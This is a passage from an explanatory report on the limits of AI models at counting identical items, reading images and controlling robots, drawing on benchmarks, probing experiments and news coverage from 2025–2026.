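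As the list grows, accuracy falls abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the model's capacity. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors beyond its boundary, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. Its last digit was usually right. The model made the same kind of error when asked for the number in words, so writing out the digits of its final answer didn't cause the mistake.

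How far a model can count sometimes depends on what the items look like, which wouldn't happen if it had a general-purpose counter. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), while Gemini 3.7 Flash managed about 350 with either. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and delimiter, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in how far they could count (on a log scale), and the combination on its own explained only 6%. The number of tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation within models. So although a tokenizer can hide the letters of a word, longer token sequences aren't the main reason that models lose count of a list.

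Small differences between models mean little here. Repeated scans of the same model usually agreed closely, but a single scan could differ from the others by 20 to 30%.

### Why reasoning rarely helps

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. A model could presumably use those tokens to count the items one by one and write down the running total.

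Some models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 in the table, did improve a lot. Sixteen of the 77 models ran out of tokens before their reasoning produced a clear boundary, so their true capacities could be higher. When Dai and Fan gave those sixteen four times as many tokens, the median gain across all 77 models rose from zero to one item, but ten of the sixteen still had no clear boundary.

Their explanation is that a model can't tie a note about identical items back to a place in the list. If it has written "50 so far", it must next find the 51st "a" in the prompt, which looks just like the 50th and the 52nd. A person would keep their place with a finger. The model can copy the list into its reasoning and number the items there, but then it is counting its own copy, which may be the wrong length. One model numbered its way to 1,000 and then wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000."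 In 434 of 697 incorrect reasoning traces, the final number didn't follow from the written work. However, these traces may not reveal how the model reached its answer, and some companies show only a summary.

The items aren't strictly identical to the network, because it also receives information about each token's position. A model that used this information precisely could go back to the 51st item. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *The Position Curse* that models often use it badly, even on lists they can count. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly, but when asked for an item by its position from the end of a 20-item list, it was right only 16.1% of the time. Further training on such questions raised the smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 32.2% to 70.8% on a related test with Python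 lists, so this isn't a fixed limit.

Reasoning helps much more when each step has something distinctive to refer to. Dai and Fan tested three models on tasks such as adding a list of numbers to a running total or following a chain of links from one word to the next. After each step, the model can write down the current total or word and find the next instruction in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links and kept running totals through all 320 updates the test allowed. GPT-5.6 Terra also went well beyond its counting capacity of 115. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost its running total at 276 updates, but the test couldn't show whether it would exceed its counting capacity of 352, which was already above the limit of 320.

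In a larger comparison, Dai and Fan described four objects and a series of swaps between them, then asked where the objects had ended up. With reasoning turned on, 12 of the 13 models did better, and the median model could track a series 4.6 times as long, but its counting capacity rose by only 7%.

### Where the count gets lost

A model that gives a wrong count may never have formed the right one, or may have formed it but failed to output it. Researchers can investigate this in open-weight models by fitting a separate linear probe at each layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal values, fitted to predict the count.

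Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 when shown ten apples, although Venkatesh's probes recovered the count almost perfectly from the first layer onward. He traced the wrong answer to a block about seven-eighths of the way through the network. Switching that block off changed the answer, so it helps cause the mistake. The leading candidate just before the block was 12, so the block replaced one wrong answer with another. Venkatesh describes it as overwriting a correct count, which fits Llama-3.2-3B better. In that model, the correct answer, 10, led for two layers before a late block replaced it with 14.

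*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about letters. The small models it tested were hardly better than random guessing at counting letters, and some answered "1" for almost every word. Probes could still find the letter count in the early layers, before the last layers suppressed it.

Dai and Fan examined six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Within a model's counting capacity, a probe on an early layer gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, and probes on the last layer did worse. Beyond that capacity, no probe gave the exact count. The signal in the early layer still rose as the list grew, but more slowly, and the signal in the last layer fell. The models therefore keep a rough signal of the list's length, but the later layers don't turn it into a correct answer. This is a weaker finding than Venkatesh's,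 whose probes covered lists of at most 15 items.

Finding a number with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Dai and Fan changed the count a probe could read at the last position in the prompt, the answer stayed the same in essentially every test. When they shifted the count at every item's position, halfway through the network, the answer changed in three of the six models, though by less than the shift, and stayed the same in the other three.

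It worked better to replace the internal values for the last eight to twelve items with those from a list of a different length. When the list continued, the model often kept counting from the other list's total. The result was exactly the predicted number in 10 of 13 cases in gpt-oss-20b, and in somewhat under half of cases in two other models. Those internal values evidently carry the count forward while the list is within the model's capacity. The experiment doesn't explain why counting breaks down on longer lists, and no edit restored correct counting there.

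The same replacement also changed where the model placed objects in the swapping task, but Dai and Fan tested this on only one model, gemma-4-26b. With reasoning off, the model's answers shifted toward the other history in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% after a dummy edit. With reasoning on, the model reread the written history and recovered the right locations in 38 of 39 cases.

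### What a code tool can fix

A model with a code tool can run `word.count('r')`, a Python command that counts the r's in a word, instead of counting them itself. Using code works well for counting letters and for long lists, provided the program receives the right text.

That condition can fail when the model has to copy the text. Dai and Fan asked two models to pass a list of identical items to a tool word for word, with no counting involved. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied lists of up to 420 items exactly, then began leaving out blocks of 50 to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 exactly, then began adding items, as many as 475 in the worst case. Even a program that counted these faulty copies correctly would return the wrong number for the original list. Giving the program a reference to the stored text, such as a file name, solves the problem because the model no longer has to copy the text.

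Text-to-speech systems also make counting errors, especially when they read the same item repeatedly. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) found that they spoke the correct number of items 94.3% of the time when reading at least six varied items. When the items were the same, they were correct 40.5% of the time with six repetitions and 6.8% with 32.

A code tool is less useful when the information to track isn't in any single piece of text. Dai and Fan give the example of a research hypothesis that has to fit every result so far, including the failures. An agent could log the results and a program could count them, but the program couldn't work out what they jointly imply unless someone had already put that into a form it could process. Dai and Fan call the ability to maintain such a running summary "task modeling" and propose counting identical items as its simplest case.

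One objection to the proposal comes from Dai and Fan's own results. Reasoning helped when an agent could name events in its notes, and it can usually do this in real work because the events differ from one another. Dai and Fan suggest that a model may still need to combine all its notes at once each time it rereads them, in which case its internal capacity would limit how many it can use. They haven't tested this, but suggest doing so by varying the length of the log.

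### Counting and long tasks

If counting measures something that long tasks need, models that count further should also complete longer tasks. Dai and Fan compared counting capacity with the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Across 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after they controlled for general ability, as measured by Epoch AI's capabilities index.

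The correlation came from a screen of 66 benchmarks, which makes a strong correlation by chance more likely, but it remained significant after correction for the number of benchmarks tested. It is less clear that counting capacity improves predictions of a model's time horizon once the model's general ability is known. The estimated improvement in accuracy was small, and its 95% interval ran from a substantial loss to a substantial gain.

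There is little direct evidence of a shared capacity. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow a chain of links as well as count, its counting capacity fell to about two-thirds of its usual value in all five scans, although it followed every chain correctly. Having to apply a rule to a grid as well as count lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity by 19%, but this drop wasn't clearly different from the effect of an easy task of the same length.

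The Claude Opus models also fit the idea poorly. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, counting capacity fell from 622 to 109, while scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Dai and Fan suggest that the newer models had become familiar with the puzzle format, which is possible but untested. They also say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

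## Reading images

Claude Opus 4.8 can count more than 100 identical items in a written list. But in *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), it gave the right count for only one of 25 realistic pictures when asked to count things such as separate patches of grassland or closed loops of rope. The problem probably starts before any counting, with how an image gets into the model and what the model can do with it afterwards.

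### How a picture becomes tokens

In the usual design, software resizes the picture and cuts it into a grid of small squares called patches. A picture 336 pixels on each side, cut into patches 14 pixels on each side, gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch consists of $14 \times 14 \times 3 = 588$ numbers, because every pixel has a value for red, green and blue. A network called an image encoder turns each patch into a list of values that also includes information about the patch's place in the grid and about the other patches. Another step converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's text tokens. The language model generates its answer from the visual tokens and the question. Designs vary, and companies publish few details about their leading models.

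Images and videos can lose detail before they reach the language model. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, so small print or a thin line may vanish. A video also loses whole moments, because the model usually receives only a sample of the frames. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.9 percentage points higher on its video questions when the limit was 500 frames per clip instead of 10.

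Exact position is also easy to lose. The tip of a clock's minute hand moves a sixtieth of a circle every minute, so for a hand of length $r$ it moves about

$$\frac{2\pi r}{60} \approx 0.105\,r$$

Between 3:14 and 3:15, the tip of an 80-pixel minute hand moves about 8 pixels, little more than half the width of an image patch. The difference is visible in the pixels, but the model's image encoder preserves it only if training has rewarded doing so. Many encoders learn by matching pictures with captions, and a caption like "a clock on a station wall" is correct whatever time the clock shows.

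*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post, describes informal tests in which models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels on the scale. They did much worse when the pointer stopped short of the labels, as an hour hand usually does, and they had to extend the line themselves.

A person who is unsure about part of a picture looks at it again. A model can attend to different visual tokens as it reasons, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the tokens themselves stay the same. To get new ones, the model needs a harness that lets it crop or enlarge the picture and submit the result as another image.

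### Tracing a rope

Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision, a benchmark of 85 items that require looking at an image repeatedly, with five items for each of 17 types of task. A program draws each layout with random positions, shapes and curves, so the correct answer is known exactly and no short description of the picture contains it. An image generator, GPT-image-2, then redraws the layout as a realistic scene. The generator could have altered the layout, but three people who did the whole test agreed with the answer key 96.1% of the time, so it can't have done this often.

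Six models took the test in July 2026 without tools, at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 10.6%, but scored zero on 11 of the 17 task types. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

In one task, a tangled rope starts at a green S and passes several labelled points, and the answer is the list of labels in order. A person follows the rope from the S to the first crossing, picks the strand that carries on in the same direction, reads the next label and continues. This is hard for a model because two strands may cross within a single patch, and the model then has to work out from the surrounding patches which strand it was following. The three participants solved all five of these items, and none of the models solved any.

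The typical error in tracing is to guess where the rope ends from where it starts, without following the part in between. Zhang and colleagues call this gestalt interpolation, and their data fit it better than a gradual loss of place. The shortest route in the test had six steps, and an observer who got each step right 90% of the time would complete it $0.9^6 = 53\%$ of the time. Across 18 runs at various reasoning settings, the models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps and never completed a route.

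When models miscount the items in a picture, they commonly miss some of them. A model finds five or six of ten items and stops, or it counts neighbouring items as one. Models missed a larger share of the items in pictures that contained more of them.

When models compare two shapes or patterns, they tend to rely on prior knowledge of what is usually true instead of measuring. On two tasks that asked which parts of a pair of panels differed, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off missed 73% of the real differences and reported 21% of the matching parts as different. At medium reasoning and above, it reported no differences, so it missed every real one and raised no false alarms. It would have got full marks if all the panels had matched, just as a model that always recommends driving gets full marks on the car-wash question.

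More reasoning did little to raise the total score either. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with reasoning off, no better than when it couldn't see the picture, and its score rose to only 10.6% as the cost per item grew nearly a hundredfold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models lack active observation, the ability to keep going back to an image to test an idea. That may be right, but the results would look much the same if the visual tokens had never contained the necessary detail. Probes like those researchers have used on counting could help distinguish these explanations, but only in models whose internal values researchers can inspect.

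The ranking of the models is also uncertain because there are only 85 items. The 95% intervals overlap, at about 6% to 19% for GPT-5.5 and about 1% to 10% for Claude Fable 5.

### Why writing vision code solves only half the problem

A program can measure a picture without understanding it, for example by counting the separate areas of green pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with agents that could write and run their own image-processing code.

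| | Model alone | Agent with code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Three people | 96.1% | |

The agents did best at matching and comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure it against each candidate. They still failed most of the 25 tracing items. Claude Fable 5 solved 10, Claude Opus 4.8 solved three, and GPT-5.5 solved one. None solved any of the five items that involved counting tangled loops.

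One item that GPT-5.5 got wrong shows how a sound method can fail on a realistic picture. The task was to count the enclosed areas in a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network whose strands don't cross, the number of enclosed areas $F$ follows from the number of strands $E$ and beads $V$:

$$F = E - V + 1$$

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, which gives $77 - 68 + 1 = 10$. GPT-5.5 used the right formula, but its code confused parts of the network with cracks in the stones and found only 67 strands and 56 beads, so its answer was 12.

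Someone who could see the picture properly would have noticed the missing beads. In a hedge maze, Claude's code mistook a shadowed hedge for a path and joined two openings that weren't connected. The agent then drew the route over its cleaned-up version of the maze, looked at it, wrote that the route never crossed a hedge, and submitted it. Code makes up for weak vision only until the code makes a mistake, because the agent needs good vision to catch it.

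The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item and cost between $2.74 and $7.63 in computing. People needed about half a minute.

### What a scene implies

The questions in ActiveVision are about things visible in the picture, as are those in BabyVision, a benchmark of basic visual tasks that young children can do. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, instead has 522 questions about what a scene implies but doesn't show, such as what happened just before a photograph was taken or whether a car would fit into a gap. Of these, 288 are about images and 234 are about videos. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly.

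GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 25 models in the October 2026 paper, with 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6%. Scale Labs, which created the benchmark with the AI company Elorian, lists the same scores for the two OpenAI models on its leaderboard and by late October had added Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4%. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so Argon and Astra are effectively tied. None of these models used tools. Astra scored 6.6% when Guo and colleagues withheld the images and videos, so few of the questions can be answered from their wording alone.

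Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives six questions that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got wrong on all three attempts. One shows a striped flag and asks which way the wind is blowing. The wind is blowing toward the camera, but the models said it was blowing from right to left across the frame. Another asks whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but the models said there was too little space.

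Some of the examples are less convincing. For one painted landscape, the reference answer is that a traveller came in from the bottom edge of the frame, and the models answered the lower left side. A strict grader would mark this wrong, but that answer hardly shows a failure to understand the scene.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging an object's size or which way it faced, and 41% to errors of latent inference, which is working out something the picture doesn't directly show. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning about correctly understood facts. When at least five models got a question wrong, typically 80% of them made the same kind of mistake.

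The boundary between perception and inference is unclear. The most common cause of error, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, which this scheme counts as latent inference. Counting it as a perception error instead would raise perception's share to 74%. Reasoning's share is small partly because the researchers excluded questions that needed calculation or specialist knowledge. But they also excluded questions that became obvious once someone enlarged the right part of the picture, yet perception still caused most of the errors.

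Agents did better here too. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it ran in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% in Codex. Across the four agents Guo and colleagues tested, missed cues fell from 154 to 110. Depth errors, in which a model treated two things that overlap in the picture as lined up in space, barely changed, from 102 to 101. Enlarging part of a flat image can reveal a small object, but it adds no information about how far away the object is.

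Longer inspection doesn't guarantee a better answer in other fields either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol on scientific images but scored about the same.

### Clocks, furniture and floor plans

On other visual tasks, scores have risen quickly. *Lost in Time*, a small study from February 2025, described models' trouble with clocks and calendars. That September, Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a benchmark of 180 specially made analogue clocks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that five people read 89.1% of them correctly, while the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a median error of one hour for the best model and three minutes for people.

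By April 2026, the best AI score for reading analogue clocks was 50.6%, from GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026). Illingworth reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7% by September, compared with 90.7% for people.

The first and last of these scores aren't strictly comparable. An intermediate leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 18.9% instead of 13.3%. From that baseline, the gain is 48 points instead of 53, which is still very large. Oddly, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored only 14.4% on the same leaderboard, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. The more recent leaders used high reasoning settings, so reasoning no longer seems to hurt clock reading.

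Epoch AI's Furniture Assembly Benchmark tests whether models can find mistakes in photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI first tried having models give people assembly instructions, but the results were often chaotic, according to Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η AI να συναρμολογήσει ένα έπιπλο IKEA;*. For the inspection task that replaced this, it built three pieces of furniture, made some deliberate mistakes and took 60 photographs. The model receives a photograph, the official manual, a zoom tool and a Python interpreter. If there is a mistake, the model has to identify the step and describe what went wrong.

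The best score rose from 28% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) to 80% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that a photograph's difficulty was not clearly related to IKEA's complexity rating. Mistakes were harder to find if they were subtle, if the camera angle was poor, or if the builder had continued for several steps afterwards. Gemini and Qwen models nearly always reported a mistake, while earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models often missed them.

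If each photograph counts as an independent test, the 95% intervals are about 18% to 41% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 68% to 88% for GPT-6 Astra. So the improvement is real for these photographs, though Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 could be chance. The photographs aren't really independent, however, because they show only three pieces of furniture. Tom's Guide also quotes Epoch's own warning that it is hard to say how far the results apply to other physical tasks. The test doesn't show that a robot could build the furniture, because it involves no handling of parts, as Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* points out.

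Models have also caught up with people at drawing floor plans. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent receives about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and draws its rooms and how they connect. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

### Why some scores have risen and others haven't

According to Illingworth, models began to improve at reading clocks once a benchmark drew attention to the gap, because every clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. This is plausible, since researchers have improved clock reading by training models on photographs labelled with the correct time. There is no direct evidence that the companies behind the leading models did the same.

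But labelled examples can't explain the difference between reading clocks and tracing ropes, because developers could produce any number of them for ropes too, using the method in Zhang and colleagues' program, which generates ropes and mazes with exact answers. If Illingworth is right, ActiveVision scores should soon rise too. ActiveVision's 10.6% is a launch score from July 2026, not much below ClockBench's 13.3% at its own launch, and ClockBench has since had a year of newer models. It is too early to call rope tracing a task that hasn't improved, because the published scores come from a single generation of models.

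Scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense are already improving. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Claude Opus 5 30.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, GPT-6 Sol 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6%. The benchmark is new, but these models came out one after another, so the low scores are hardly a sign that progress has stopped. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named those two models as the leaders on Epoch's capabilities index. The visual results given here predate both.

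A more promising difference is how easily a model can put what it sees into words. One sentence can describe the position of a clock's hands. A manual breaks furniture into steps and parts, and a floor plan can be described in statements such as "the kitchen opens onto the hall". Once a model has written such a description, it can reason well about the text. Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision so that no short description would be enough, and the models did very badly on it. This result fits the explanation, but nobody has tested it by varying how describable a task is while keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues expect their tasks to get easier as models learn to describe images better.

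The best models now usually succeed at short visual questions, but elementary mistakes are still concentrated in perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 elementary questions, some with images, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, although the researchers had built the test from questions that at least one leading model had failed. Across all 18 models tested, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

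Differences in tool access exaggerate the contrast between benchmarks. The furniture test provides a zoom tool and Python, while the headline scores on ActiveVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense come from models without tools. With tools, the best scores are 80% on the furniture test, 59.3% on the subset of Humanity's Sixth Sense and 50.6% on ActiveVision. These scores still differ, but by much less than 80% and 10.6%. They also come from different models, since the ActiveVision agents are older than GPT-6 Astra.

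The human scores come from only three people on ActiveVision and five on the original ClockBench, too few to represent adults in general. This hardly matters for ActiveVision, where the lowest human score was 94.1% and no model reached 11% without tools. It matters more for clocks, where the remaining gap is 24 points and five other people might have scored noticeably higher or lower. Humanity's Sixth Sense included only questions whose answers reviewers agreed on unanimously, which almost guarantees a high human score. For the furniture test, neither Tom's Guide nor IT之家 gives a human score, so it is unclear whether a careful amateur with the manual would do better or worse than GPT-6 Astra's 80%.

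## Acting in the physical world

Building furniture, unlike checking photographs of it, would require a robot to pick up screws, which is difficult to program. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people perform without effort can be the hardest to program.

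Hans Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for why seeing and moving are harder to automate than abstract reasoning. Natural selection has been improving the way animals see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. People see and move without effort because large, highly developed parts of the brain do the work unconsciously, but they find algebra hard because the brain has had little time to adapt to it. Engineers therefore have far more to reproduce when they try to copy the older skills.

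The older skills are also hard to put into words. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, points out that telling a robot to pick up a knife is useless if it lacks the basic skill, and that people can't explain the skill because they don't consciously understand it.

Some recent successes fit the evolutionary explanation poorly. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, well under the human world record. Yet Karol Hausman, a cofounder of Physical Intelligence, says in the same article that picking up a Coke can is very difficult. Running is at least as old as grasping, so evolutionary age can't explain why robots are so much better at running. A more likely reason is that a sprinting robot mostly has to control its own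 body, which its engineers know in detail, while a robot that handles objects has to deal with unfamiliar shapes, weights and surfaces.

The main objection to Moravec's paradox is that it may partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to compare. Chess and walking fit the paradox, but adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. Moravec did not have a representative list of tasks, and such a list might show little relation between what is easy for people and what is hard for machines. Grasping is still hard for robots, but the objection is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law.

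### The control loop

To pick up a mug, a robot has to locate the mug and its own hand, plan a grasp, and move. It then has to sense whether its fingers are touching the mug and whether the mug is slipping, and correct its grip before the mug falls. Every movement changes the scene, so the robot has to repeat these steps continually.

A language model can handle a small or a large part of the loop. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, it only did the planning, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. To clean up a spill, for example, the model would list steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill, and other software had to turn each step into movements. Producing those movements proved to be a bigger bottleneck than planning.

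The next year, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting vision-language-action model, RT-2, received a camera image and an instruction and output the position and rotation of the robot's gripper as numbers. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, could issue only one to three commands a second. Newer models of this kind are smaller and faster. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second's worth of movement. However, models of this size are less adaptable than the leading general-purpose models.

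General-purpose models can also choose the movements themselves, but they are slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimated that controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Models with reasoning off produced 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model produced each command. Even then, no model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up.

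Even a model that is otherwise very good with a robot can have difficulty correcting its actions. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster with a robot dog than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed, but it struggled to use the dog to move a beach ball precisely. A ball may roll differently after every nudge, so a plan made in advance soon goes out of date.

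Sensing contact may matter less than engineers assumed. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult chores says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after training on demonstrations by people operating the robots remotely.

### Nine models in the same humanoid body

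On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that nine models attempted ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote and ran code to direct the robot. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the benchmark doesn't test the part of humanoid control that every model failed at in Anthropic's study.

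The models had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for later. In the scored attempts, the researchers changed the room layout, the lighting and other details. The scores therefore measure both what a model can do unprepared and how well it learns from practice.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100 and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Its score is higher than its success rate because unfinished attempts earn partial credit. If a completed attempt is worth 100 points, its 39 unfinished attempts averaged about 26.

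All nine models got full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse. GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks on the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If full marks means ten successes in ten attempts, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it completed only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

Grasping was the persistent problem. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models put a total of five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate experiment, seven models broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile.

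Laurente-Ticong gives no score for a person operating the same simulated robot, so the models' zero on laundry is hard to interpret. Cloth is difficult to simulate, and the virtual fingers may grip it badly no matter who controls them. If a person could easily load the machine using the same robot, that would show that the models were at fault.

The total scores are rising fast. The benchmark included three pairs of successive versions:

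| Earlier version | Score | Later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |

In each pair, the later version scored at least 20 points higher, and the earliest of these models came out only in September 2026. Telling whether any of the gain came from better grasping would require scores for the individual tasks.

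### Household chores

The most quoted figure for household robots comes from Stanford University's AI Index 2026, which reports that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, according to Bug.hr's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*. It is based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities, on which the best result was 12.4%. On RLBench, an older set of simulated tasks, the best systems reached 89.4%, up from 48% in 2022, according to ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* (2026).

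Both the 89.4% and the 12.4% come from simulations, although ZDNet Korea presents the latter as a result from real homes. The 89.4% is for fairly short manipulation tasks, while the 12.4%, from BEHAVIOR-1K, is for longer chores in realistic rooms. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how much performance drops when a robot leaves the simulator. Both figures predate the models of late 2026.

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that in Figure's more recent tests of its own humanoids, the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 real homes they had not trained in. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, all of which the robots had trained for elsewhere. The 56% therefore measures how well a few practised skills carry over to new rooms, and it can't be compared directly with the 12.4% on a much broader set of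 chores.

Commercial robots mostly do simpler work. According to Epoch AI, companies already use robots for warehouse picking, delivery and underwater navigation, and purpose-built systems work well for these tasks.

### How much depends on the interface

A robot's control software determines what a model can see, which commands it can give and how often. The evaluation company Robocurve tested the effect of this software by having OpenAI's Astra stand three bottles upright with real robotic arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Robocurve then added tools, developed with OpenAI's Codex, that let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a new response after each one. The same model, with the same allowance of model calls, then succeeded in all 10 attempts, Laurente-Ticong reports. The median completion time fell from 16.6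 minutes to 4, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

With only ten attempts per condition, the 95% intervals for the success rate are wide, at about 19% to 81% for the original controls and 69% to 100% for the modified ones. If the controls made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time. The results are good evidence that the interface caused some of the original failures, but they don't establish that the success rate doubled, and results from standing up bottles may not apply to folding a shirt.

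In July, Berman and colleagues found similar effects in a kitchen simulator. When models had to direct a robotic arm movement by movement, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks. The researchers then added a small red cursor that the model could move over the camera image to identify the object at that point and its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Maps showing the depth of the whole scene made little difference, so models seem to benefit more from precise information about one point than from a large amount of extra visual information.

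Giving a language model a better tool doesn't help if the model uses it badly. Understanding Robots reports that MolmoAct, a specialised vision-language-action model, completed 86% of the kitchen tasks on its own. When Berman and colleagues let language models supervise MolmoAct, every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview often replaced MolmoAct's movements when they would have worked. It was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, and solved a significant share of them.

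GPT-6 Astra's results also vary with the interface. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) describes an Nvidia test on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Without additional training on robot data, Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it chose actions directly and 74.8% when it worked in a continuous Codex session. The best specialised model on the public leaderboard had 51.0%, although Nvidia didn't run that model in the same test. Each success cost about $36.40 in the Codex session and $1.96 with direct control. Direct control averaged 18.56 seconds per response, while specialised models respond within milliseconds.

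The model and the interface can't always be separated, because a model can write part of the interface itself. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, an agent that had only low-level commands but wrote code that matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. If models can increasingly build the tools they need, a failure caused by poor controls may still count as the model's failure.

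### Can a model learn the physical world from text?

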